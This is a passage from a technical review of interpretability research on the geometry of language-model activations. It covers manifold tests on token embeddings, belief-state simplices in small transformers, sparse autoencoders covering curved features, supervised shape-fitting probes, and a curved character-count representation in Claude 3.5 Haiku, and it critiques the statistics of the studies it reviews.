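They state that their p-values account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the number of tokens, even a few rejections are strong evidence, but if it covers only the several radii tested at each token, most of the rejections could be due to chance. A few p-values, such as 3 in 100 million for GPT-2, would be surprising even in that case.

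The tokens that failed the fibre bundle test in GPT-2 include "laughable", "nuance", "affect", "wins" and the fragment "aunder". In Mistral they include "monitor", and in Llemma the only one is "pax". Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings cause some of the irregularities, since "affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb. Many tokens that pass also have several meanings, so testing this explanation requires comparing how common multiple meanings are among tokens that fail and tokens that pass. Robinson and colleagues describe the failing tokens in Pythia as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but their list also contains "psychotic", "Hebrew", "reasonable" and "Austria".

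Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but different tokens fail in each model. Robinson and colleagues attribute this difference to training, though tokens that failed by chance would also differ between models.

Their other argument is that the estimated dimension varies greatly from token to token. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) traces much of this variation to a cluster of short vectors near the origin. Suppose most token vectors have length 1 and are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they are about 1.41 apart. Each is only about 1 away from any vector near the origin, so its nearest neighbours are all in this cluster, at almost the same distance. The number of neighbours therefore jumps when the search radius reaches about 1, and this sudden increase produces a very high dimension estimate.

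Quemy reran the published test on 4,000 tokens from GPT-2. Removing the shortest tenth of the vectors lowered the median dimension at small radii from 507 to 41. At large radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57. Three tokens failed the manifold test before the removal and two failed afterwards, again close to one in a thousand. The extreme dimensions thus come mainly from the short vectors, but the few test failures remain unexplained.

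Local dimension may still be informative when measured over larger neighbourhoods. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) counted the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 Medium, tokens whose neighbourhoods needed fewer components tended to have neighbours with similar meanings.

### From token embeddings to activations

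Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not remove irregularities. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, the spaces of sequences with w and w + 1 tokens can't both be manifolds. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a generic transformer carries the irregularities to its output. This requires observing more than 2wd/ℓ output tokens, where ℓ is the width of the model and d is the dimension of a manifold containing all the token embeddings. For Mistral, with w and ℓ both 4,096 and d estimated at 48, the minimum is 97 tokens.

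"Generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, but a trained transformer could be an exception. The estimate of d is also a median, whereas a manifold that contains every token must have at least the highest local dimension. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave that experiment to future work.

Even if the theorem applies, it concerns the set of all possible inputs, not the activations for one concept. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, could be smooth even if many token embeddings were irregular, because it represents a running total that no single token embedding contains. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the result as compatible with its finding that activations after the first layer have low dimension. *Revisiting Anisotropy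 in Language Transformers* (2026) responds by assuming only that activations lie near a manifold within small neighbourhoods of related meanings.

Activations can have a low estimated dimension without forming a manifold. For example, three curves that meet at a point have dimension 1 almost everywhere, but no neighbourhood of the meeting point looks like a line. That point would have little effect on a dimension estimate averaged over thousands of activations, though it may be where one category branches into two.

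## Uncertainty between categories as a point in a simplex

In Park and colleagues' simplices, the corners represent categories and the interior has no meaning. A simplex can also represent uncertainty about a hidden state. Each corner then represents certainty about one state, and each interior point represents a set of probabilities across the states. This version is easier to test because, in an artificial language with known rules, we can calculate which point each text should produce.

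### One update in a triangle

A hidden Markov model generates tokens from a state that the reader never sees. At each step, it moves from its current state i to a state j and emits a token x, with a probability T_ij(x) that depends only on i. An ideal observer who knows these probabilities maintains a belief state, which gives a probability η_i to each hidden state. After the token x, Bayes's rule gives the new belief

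η′_j = Σ_i η_i T_ij(x) / P(x).

The numerator adds up the probabilities of every way of reaching state j while emitting x. Dividing by P(x), the total probability of x under the old belief, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process with three states, each with its own token: A, B or C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the resulting state's token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

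Suppose the observer starts with 1/3 for each state and the first token is A. The possible move leaves the probabilities equal, so the new belief is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next token is B, the observer first allows for a possible move, which changes the belief to about 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. The observer then multiplies each probability by that state's chance of emitting B, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009, and divides by their total to get 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

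To plot these beliefs, we put the corners of a triangle at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) and average them, using the probabilities as weights:

| Text so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Point in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0.50, 0.29), the centre |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | (0.11, 0.06) |
| A A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.02, 0.01), almost at corner 1 |
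| A B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | (0.62, 0.05), near the edge from corner 1 to corner 2 |

Each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer that token's corner. With three possible tokens, repeating this gives copies within copies, so the beliefs for all possible texts form a fractal.

### The triangle inside a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 dimensions in its residual stream, to predict the next token of this process. They then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations to the correct beliefs. The activations reproduced the fractal in the plane given by this map. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

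In this process, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so any model that predicts well must contain the belief in some form. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. This process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the observer still needs the first bit to predict the third.

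This process has 5 hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. Distances between the beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variance in distances between the points read from the model, while distances between next-token probabilities explained only 31 per cent. The transformer therefore retains information that is useful only for predicting tokens after the next one. No single layer contained the full geometry, so the researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to find it. Combining layers also gives the regression more inputs, which makes a good fit easier.

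These results don't show how the model calculates a belief. The update rule computes each belief from the previous one, whereas attention processes all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examined the attention and feed-forward parts of a one-layer transformer trained on the three-state process. The vector that attention copied from each token pointed to one of three corners of a triangle, and the vector's weight fell exponentially with the token's distance from the current position.

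The researchers explain this as an approximation to Bayes's rule that starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token. For the text "A B" in the example above, adding the corrections gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, which can't be a belief because probabilities can't be negative. In the trained model, the activations after attention also formed an incorrect fractal, which the feed-forward part turned into the correct one.

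### Several beliefs at once

A simplex over every combination of hidden states soon becomes too large for a model. Ten variables with three states each have 59,049 combinations, so a joint belief needs 59,048 dimensions. Ten separate beliefs need only 20. In general, for variables with d₁, …, d_N states, the two counts are

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1, and factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

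The smaller version can lose the connection between variables. Suppose two variables can each be "on" or "off", and let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second are on. A belief about the four combinations is a point in a tetrahedron, while p and q give a point in a square. If the variables are independent given the text, p and q determine the whole belief. But if the observer knows that the variables are either both on or both off, with equal probability, then p and q are both 0.5. They would also be 0.5 if all four combinations were equally likely, so both beliefs are the same point in the square.

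In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers learn the joint belief or the factored one. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 432, so a token's number did not reveal its five parts. Each process needs two dimensions, so the joint belief needs 242 and the factored one needs 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance in the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The main model had 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint belief, but models with 480 gave similar results.

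The five beliefs also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the dimensions needed for the five processes added up to 14, and all five together needed 12. Before training, the subspaces overlapped substantially.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become linked and a factored representation loses information. At every noise level, the models' representations still settled into about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later expanded into additional dimensions. The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. A simpler explanation may be that the separate beliefs account for most of what the model can predict, and networks often learn the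 strongest patterns first, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

### Searching for belief simplices in Gemma

It is much less clear whether language models use such simplices for ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues found no sign of mixtures for sentences that left the weekday uncertain, but other variables might behave differently. Nobody can specify the hidden states that generate English, so researchers usually have no correct belief to compare with the activations.

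*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for simplices without knowing the states in advance. The method grouped the 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B by whether their dictionary vectors lay in a common low-dimensional subspace, then fitted a simplex to each group's contribution to the activations. Thirteen groups looked like simplices, eleven with three corners and two with four. Three groups of randomly chosen features passed the same screening.

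A simplex can appear without representing uncertainty. Suppose one feature responds to first-person text, another to second-person text and a third to third-person text. Their activations might fill out a triangle even if the model only sorts text into three types. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If the position in the triangle represents a mixture, it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, separately for texts near the corners and texts in the interior. Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one test:

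| Apparent topic of the group | Near the corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (26 features) | Passed | Passed | Labels too unclear |
| Syntactic complexity | Passed | Passed | Labels too unclear |
| Person and complexity | Failed | Passed | Labels too unclear |
| Syntactic role (22 features) | Failed | Passed | Labels too unclear |
| Grammatical person | Passed | Failed | 0.42 |

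None of the random groups passed either test in the reported data, although one did according to one of the paper's captions. Three groups are also a small baseline. If passing had nothing to do with how the groups were formed, there would still be a 29 per cent chance that all three random groups failed. The comparison also favours the simplex, because a position in a triangle gives two numbers to predict from and a single feature gives only one. It would be fairer to compare the simplex with the best pair of features.

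The steering score is the share of generated texts that matched the target corner's description. The group for grammatical person scored highest, but one random group reached 0.36. The second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unsteered text, and the grammatical-person group lost its advantage in the interior, where uncertain texts should lie. Levinson regards the results as preliminary evidence and notes that confirming them would require texts with known hidden states.

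### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created such texts by adding a hidden variable. Gemma 2 2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The hidden variable determined which one. It had eight states arranged in a ring, one for each direction, and it stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. Jerpelea could calculate Gemma's token probabilities under each direction, and therefore the ideal observer's belief at every token. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters, the student, on the text alone.

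Jerpelea used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the observer's belief from the student's activations. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest predicted probability was the true one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

One control student learned from unsteered text, and its activations predicted the belief poorly. A second control learned from text in which the hidden variable could jump to any of the other seven states, and it reached an R² of 0.41. Most of the original student's score therefore requires only recognising the eight directions. The remaining 0.08 may come from having learned which states are neighbours. The original student and the second control scored about the same before the first change of state in each document, where this information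 does not help, which supports that explanation.

Jerpelea also examined how the student arranges the eight states themselves, as distinct from how it represents a belief about them. The average activations for the states formed a ring in the correct order. However, the previous state is always a neighbour of the current one, so any trace of it pulls each state's average towards those of its neighbours, much as copying produced the graphs in Arditi's experiment. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the first two principal components.

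A direct search still found a plane in which the states followed the ring. This plane explained 38 per cent of the variance between the states, more than the plane for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both controls, the true order ranked near the middle. The ring is a modest part of the arrangement, because a given order would explain an average of 29 per cent (2/7) of the variance for eight random points. It could not represent the whole belief, because probabilities for eight states need seven dimensions and a ring has only two.

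The experiment included no interventions on the student, so it does not show whether the student uses either geometry. It also does not show whether ordinary English contains variables that behave like the planted one.

### Beliefs about a mean and a spread

A belief can also be about a continuous quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities can be compared directly with that distribution. After about 100 numbers, the probabilities closely matched the distribution.

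The activations for means from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, lay along a smooth curve. Those for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with a mean of 500, lay along another. Several other models had similar curves.

When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the output at a mean of 500 was much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. They conclude that straight-line steering takes activations away from the states that represent normal distributions.

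Another possible reading is that the wide output partly represents uncertainty between two means. Halfway between the simplex corners for means of 300 and 700, the two are equally likely, and the corresponding output would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. If this reading is right, the output should have two peaks.

Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of Llama's output soon reached 700, while its spread first widened and then took about 300 numbers to recover. An ideal observer who assumed a single unchanging distribution would have estimated a mean of only 392 after those 300 numbers. Llama adapted faster than this observer, but so would an ideal observer who expected occasional changes.

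The model doesn't seem to store the mean and the spread as separate contributions, since adding positions on the two curves failed to predict the activations for new combinations. One reason may be that the two quantities interact in the output. The log probability of a number x under a normal distribution contains the term xμ/σ², so halving the standard deviation σ quadruples the effect of a given change in the mean μ on this term.

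*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati et al., 2026) extended this work to stories. After each sentence, a language model was asked to rate the story from 0 to 10 for six emotions, such as happiness and fear. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the activations on the story alone, and steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings. But the ratings are not necessarily probabilities, since a 5 for happiness may reflect certainty that a story is moderately happy. There is also no known correct belief to compare them with.

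### Sums of polytopes from attention

Attention gives a more general reason to expect polytopes. An attention head assigns each available position a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors at those positions and lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads.

The Minkowski sum of several sets is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each. For example, a horizontal triangle plus a vertical line segment gives a prism. Factored beliefs also form Minkowski sums, such as the square for two independent two-state beliefs, which is the sum of two line segments.

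In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, which is that activations in general are sums of points from a few polytopes, whose corners they call archetypes. The activation for part of a picture of a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" in a polytope of animals with one near "brown" in a polytope of colours. Steering would then have a natural end point, since pushing an activation past a corner takes it out of the polytope.

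The argument from attention gives the hypothesis only limited support. It applies to any transformer, even an untrained one, and the corners it provides are the value vectors of the current input, whereas the hypothesis requires the same archetypes across many inputs. In the one-layer model that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, the corners were nearly fixed because each value vector depended mainly on its token. In deeper layers, value vectors also depend on the context. The feed-forward parts also add vectors that need not be weighted averages.

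Fel and colleagues describe their experimental evidence, which comes from the vision model DINOv2, as preliminary. They found that straight lines between two activations quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex sets is convex and should contain those straight lines. The result fits better if different inputs use different polytopes.

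They also found that weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image could reconstruct its activations as accurately as an SAE with 32,000 features, and that the archetypes tended to be active in groups. This comparison favors the archetypes, because they were chosen for each image, while the SAE's dictionary is shared by all images. DINOv2's training also compares images with a large set of prototypes, which may encourage this geometry, so the findings need to be tested separately in language models.

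Even if the hypothesis is correct, the activations of one layer may not reveal which polytopes produced them. A regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but it is also the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. The hexagon could therefore represent three features with two states each or two features with three states each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find out which vectors the model combined.

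## Methods that search for the shape of a feature

Researchers found many of the shapes described so far by picking a concept, plotting its activations and recognising a ring or a triangle. A more systematic method is to list candidate shapes and measure how well each one fits, but this misses any shape not on the list. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can split activations into parts without knowing the concept, but someone then has to work out which parts belong together.

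### Testing a list of candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, define each candidate shape by a rule for the distance between labels. Let the label y run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On a line, the distance between two dates is δ = |y_i − y_j|. On a circle of radius 1, it is the length of the chord between them,

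d = 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)).

The first and last days of the year are therefore as far apart as possible on the line but at the same point on the circle. The other candidates include a semicircle, logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, and a set of clusters in which any two different labels are a distance of 1 apart.

For each candidate, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Find points whose distances match the rule as closely as possible. Classical multi-dimensional scaling does this by squaring the distances, subtracting the row and column averages, and using the leading eigenvectors as coordinates. Tiblias and colleagues kept three coordinates.
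2. Use ridge regression to fit a linear map W from the activations to these points.
3. Apply W to held-out activations x and calculate the stress, S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σd_ij².

The score is −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. A score of 2.3 means that the sum of the squared errors is 10 per cent of the sum of the squared distances.

The prompts described three people, with sentences such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and ended with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". The researchers recorded the activation at the last token and labelled it with the date for the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave these scores:

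| Quantity | Best shape | Its score | Score of a plain line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Circle | 2.21 | 1.73 |
| Season | Clusters | 6.42 | 6.13 |
| Warm or cold month | Six-way tie | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Duration | Logarithmic line | 2.71 | 1.63 |
| Year of a historical event | Semicircle | 2.07 | 1.91 |
| How often something recurs | Logarithmic line | 3.70 | 2.14 |
| Time of day | Circle | 1.25 | 0.84 |
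| Part of the day | Clusters | 6.54 | 6.05 |

The best-scoring shapes were nearly the same in six other models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The shape also depended on the question in the prompt. Sentences about dates gave a circle when the question was who came first, but clusters when it was who did something in spring.

### What a winning shape leaves open

Almost every candidate shape scores high for the seasons. If the four clusters form a tetrahedron, a linear map can send its corners anywhere, even onto a line, so a good fit for clusters guarantees a good fit for the other shapes. The exception was a ring with a distance of 1 between neighbouring seasons and 2 between opposite ones. No four points in ordinary space have those distances. The closest the algorithm can get is a square, which would score 2.86 even with perfect activations, and the seven models scored 2.83 to 3.05. The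 ring's low score is therefore a result of its distance rule and not evidence about the models.

When a feature has only two labels, such as warm and cold, every candidate shape describes the same pair of points, except the circle, which puts both labels, coded as 0 and 1, in the same place. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such features.

The scores are also hard to compare between shapes. If the labels are evenly spread and the map places every activation at a random point on the candidate shape, the expected score is 0.97 for a circle but 0.41 for a line. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels for dates, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00 in three models, close to this estimate. For most tasks, they ran this control only on the winning shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stress for dates is 29 per cent of the calculated chance level for the circle and 27 per cent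 for the line, so the circle's win may be due more to the scoring than to the activations. The circle for time of day is barely better than chance. Tiblias and colleagues found no clear structure for that task at the last token, although they did find a circle at the token for the time.

The margin in favor of the logarithmic line was much larger. But the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues say may have produced the result.

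Cross-validation often failed to separate the winner from the next two or three candidates. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 random resamples of the data, which made nearly all the wins statistically significant. Resampling can show that a small difference is stable within one dataset, but it adds no new prompts and does not correct a bias in the score. The researchers also suggest that a model may hold several valid geometries at once. This is plausible for a curve that bends through many dimensions, since one linear map can project it to a line and another to a circle.

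They also added noise to the subspace found for dates, at the date token in the first layer. This lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces with fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The subspace evidently contains information the model uses, but noise would lower accuracy similarly whether that information lay on a line, on a circle or in clusters.

### Two ways for an SAE to cover a circle

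SAEs don't need labels or candidate shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how separate dictionary vectors can represent a curved shape.

Two perpendicular dictionary vectors with the coefficients cos θ and sin θ exactly reproduce every point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. This is a global solution, because the same two vectors are used for the whole circle. A local solution could use twelve vectors spaced 30 degrees apart, each active only near its own angle, like one feature per month. With only the nearest vector active, the average squared error is 2.3 per cent of the squared radius, and activating the two nearest reduces it to zero.

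Training tends to favour the local solution, as Engels and colleagues saw with their artificial circle. For the months, this solution introduces a small error and uses ten extra dictionary entries. Someone who labels the twelve vectors one at a time will find twelve months and may never notice the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of at most k vectors can rebuild every point on it to within a set error, where k is the number of dimensions the manifold spans. They proved that an idealised decoder does this if k dictionary vectors span the right subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and the cosine between any two dictionary vectors has an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, which spans two dimensions, that limit is 1/3.

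However, the SAEs studied cannot use negative coefficients, as the idealised decoder can. With only non-negative coefficients, at least three vectors are needed to reach every point on a circle around the origin. Three vectors 120 degrees apart have cosines of −0.5, which exceeds the limit. The two-vector solution is therefore a useful ideal that these SAEs could not reach for such a circle.

The local solution has two forms. In shattering, the patches barely overlap, so roughly one vector is active at a time. In dilution, many overlapping vectors are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

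### Dilution in practice

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known shapes. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point the sum of points on four of them. SAEs with a dictionary of 512 vectors came closest to capture when they could use about four vectors at once, and showed dilution when they could use many more.

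The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as age, temperature, colour, year and day of the week. For each concept, they added dictionary vectors one at a time, choosing the most useful at each step, and measured how well the group rebuilt the concept's activations. On average, the fit kept improving well after the number of vectors exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold spans, as dilution predicts.

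In most SAEs, some of the vectors for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years instead of during a single period of the timeline. Other vectors carried information about the decade. A year can be identified only by combining the two kinds.

Different vectors responded most strongly near different days of the week. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as the shattering of a continuous shape. But one vector per day is a reasonable description if the days are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found. Whether shattering is a fault of the SAE depends on whether activations fill the space between the patches.

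Bhalla and colleagues also report that steering along their manifolds changes the output smoothly. They moved activations in straight steps from one average to the next, so this result supports the order of the averages but doesn't test whether the path between them should curve.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads a manifold over many dictionary vectors, a second method has to find the group. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, but this can fail in both solutions. The two vectors of the global solution are perpendicular, and Bhalla and colleagues point out that vectors for neighbouring patches need not be similar either. They therefore grouped vectors by when they are active, using the Ising model from physics:

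p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i).

Here s_i is 1 if vector i is active and −1 if not. The number h_i accounts for how often vector i is active overall. J_ij measures how strongly vectors i and j tend to be active together, after controlling for the other vectors. Capture should produce mostly positive values of J, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. An algorithm then groups vectors whose J values are large in absolute value.

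In a test on nine vectors, three each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one vector is active given that another is, worked about as well. Across the full dictionary of one SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

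A group of this kind is only a candidate manifold. Features for French, German and Spanish text would also be mutually exclusive, although languages have no natural order. Bhalla and colleagues therefore check whether a group's activity is low-dimensional, but three unrelated categories would also pass that check, because they form a flat triangle. They call the whole procedure a workaround, because vectors that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

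Some evidence also supports working with groups of dictionary vectors. When the researchers compared different SAEs, individual vectors matched poorly but the patterns of activity along a given manifold matched well, so the manifold is more stable across SAEs than the vectors used to represent it.

### Learning what can be read from the activations

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, offers a compromise between proposing a shape and searching without labels. The researcher supplies a value z for each activation x, such as a song's release year, but no distances. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict z itself. The Manifold Probe also chooses which function of z to predict, by minimising

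Σ(f(z_i) − w·x_i − b)² + penalties,

where the penalties favour smooth functions f and small weights w. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would fit perfectly. After finding the most predictable function f₁, the probe looks for the next one, f₂, which must be uncorrelated with f₁, and so on. A second regression finds the direction u_k in which activations move as f_k changes. Together these give the curve

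φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z).

For a plain circle, the method should return a sine and a cosine and then find nothing more to predict. For a straight line, it should return z, up to shift and scale.

Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using about 29,500 songs, films and books, and about 17,400 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, but several others were also predictable, so the curve bends through several dimensions. For places, the probe found a function that was more predictable than either latitude or longitude.

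Rotating the first five time functions within the space they span gave five functions that picked out different decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on held-out works. Rotating 32 functions of location in the same way picked out many individual states. The same subspace can therefore be described using smooth waves or local patches, depending partly on the choice of coordinates. These two descriptions correspond to Bhalla and colleagues' global and local solutions.

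Modell steered the model by adding 100 times φ(z) to the activation at the end of a work's title, for target years from 1950 to 2020. Compared with runs without steering, this raised the probability of answers close to the target year, with the strongest effects in layers 8 and 14. A comparison with steering along a single "later year" direction would better test whether the curve's bends matter.

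The theory behind the probe also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text, but release dates are related to artist and style, which belong to particular periods. Some of the recovered functions may therefore describe the kind of work rather than its release date. The method also needs tens of thousands of examples for large models, although reducing the dimension of the activations first can lower that number.

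### Patterns across a whole dictionary

The methods described so far look for the shape of one concept. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) instead studies the overall arrangement of an SAE's dictionary vectors, using Gemma 2 2B.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms such as man–woman–king–queen, where the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They searched the dictionary vectors and found "mostly noise", then turned to the model's own activations for pairs such as countries and capitals. In an early layer, the main direction of variation reflected word length. This distorted the parallelogram, because going from "Austria" to "Vienna" shortens the word by one letter, while "Switzerland" to "Bern" shortens it by seven.

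Removing such distractions with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. However, this analysis looks for directions that separate the labeled relations, so it can tighten groups even if the labels are arbitrary. Li and colleagues report no shuffled-label control for this step.

At the next scale, they did use baselines to test whether features that are active in the same passages also point in similar directions. They recorded which of about 16,000 features were active together in 256-token blocks from 50,000 documents, and grouped the features from this record alone. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. The agreement between these groups and groups based only on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction,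 with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random vectors.

These figures rule out chance, but with so many features even a modest effect can be highly statistically significant. Some agreement is also expected from how an SAE works, since features that point in similar directions tend to respond to the same activations. An SAE trained on a model with random weights would provide a stricter baseline.

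At the largest scale, the cloud of dictionary vectors is wider in some directions than in others. Its variance along successive principal components falls roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. The slope is −0.47 in layer 12, where the hundredth component has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first, and −0.24 in layer 0, where it has about 33 per cent. Random vectors with no preferred direction would give a much flatter curve. Li and colleagues do not explain what causes the pattern, and it does not identify any particular concept.

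### Directions or shapes as the basic unit

Bhalla and colleagues propose that interpretability research should treat geometric objects, rather than individual directions, as its basic units. They argue that this would explain several known problems with SAEs. Different training runs may produce different dictionaries because there are many ways to cover the same curve with patches. Steering with one dictionary vector may fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. Automatic labelling may fail because a single patch has no clear meaning on its own. These explanations are reasonable, but each problem could have other causes, and the experiments did not test how much curved shapes contribute to each one.

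Some researchers are already building tools around units larger than a single direction. Goodfire has developed block-sparse featurizers, which replace each dictionary vector with a block of directions that become active together, and has tried them on vision models. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) treats some features as functions defined over a manifold. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of data points and derives conditions for when one SAE feature can represent it and when several are necessary.

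There is also a good case for keeping directions as the default. Straight lines are much easier to work with, as Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* acknowledges. Modell regards curved manifolds as compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, because their shape determines which functions of a concept a dot product can compute. The output layer uses only dot products, so directions are enough to describe that step whatever shape the representations have. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found no clearly irreducible interpretable features other than days and months.

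The disagreement is mainly about whether to describe each concept's contribution to an activation with one number or several. More numbers nearly always give a better fit, so a better fit alone does not justify using several. A fair comparison would give both descriptions the same number of coordinates and test which better predicts new data. For example, twelve separate directions can indicate which month a text mentions, but a circle also predicts that an activation halfway between the averages for December and January should act like a date around New Year.

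## Whether models compute with the shapes found in them

A shape can fit the activations well and still play no part in the model's calculations. In one detailed study, Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle but computes which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8. In another, attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do use a shape, rotating a curve of character counts to detect when a line is nearly full.

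### Why the character count lies on a curve

Many texts, such as old emails and scanned articles, have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, the lines are 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the correct next token is a newline.

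A linear probe recovers the count from Haiku's activations with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve that twists through six dimensions. A good linear fit therefore does not show that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

A straight line would represent the counts poorly. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so high counts would need very long vectors, but transformers rescale their activations, which would squeeze the counts together again. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would separate them well but take 150 dimensions.

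A curve is a compromise between the two. If we place 150 counts around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. We can then add waves that go around two and three times, and rescale the vectors to length 1:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√3.

This curve uses six dimensions instead of two and places neighbours 0.09 apart, but the cosine similarity between distant counts rises and falls, as it does for a bent loop of dates. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Haiku and showed that they appear when each vector should resemble only its neighbours but the vectors have to fit into a few dimensions.

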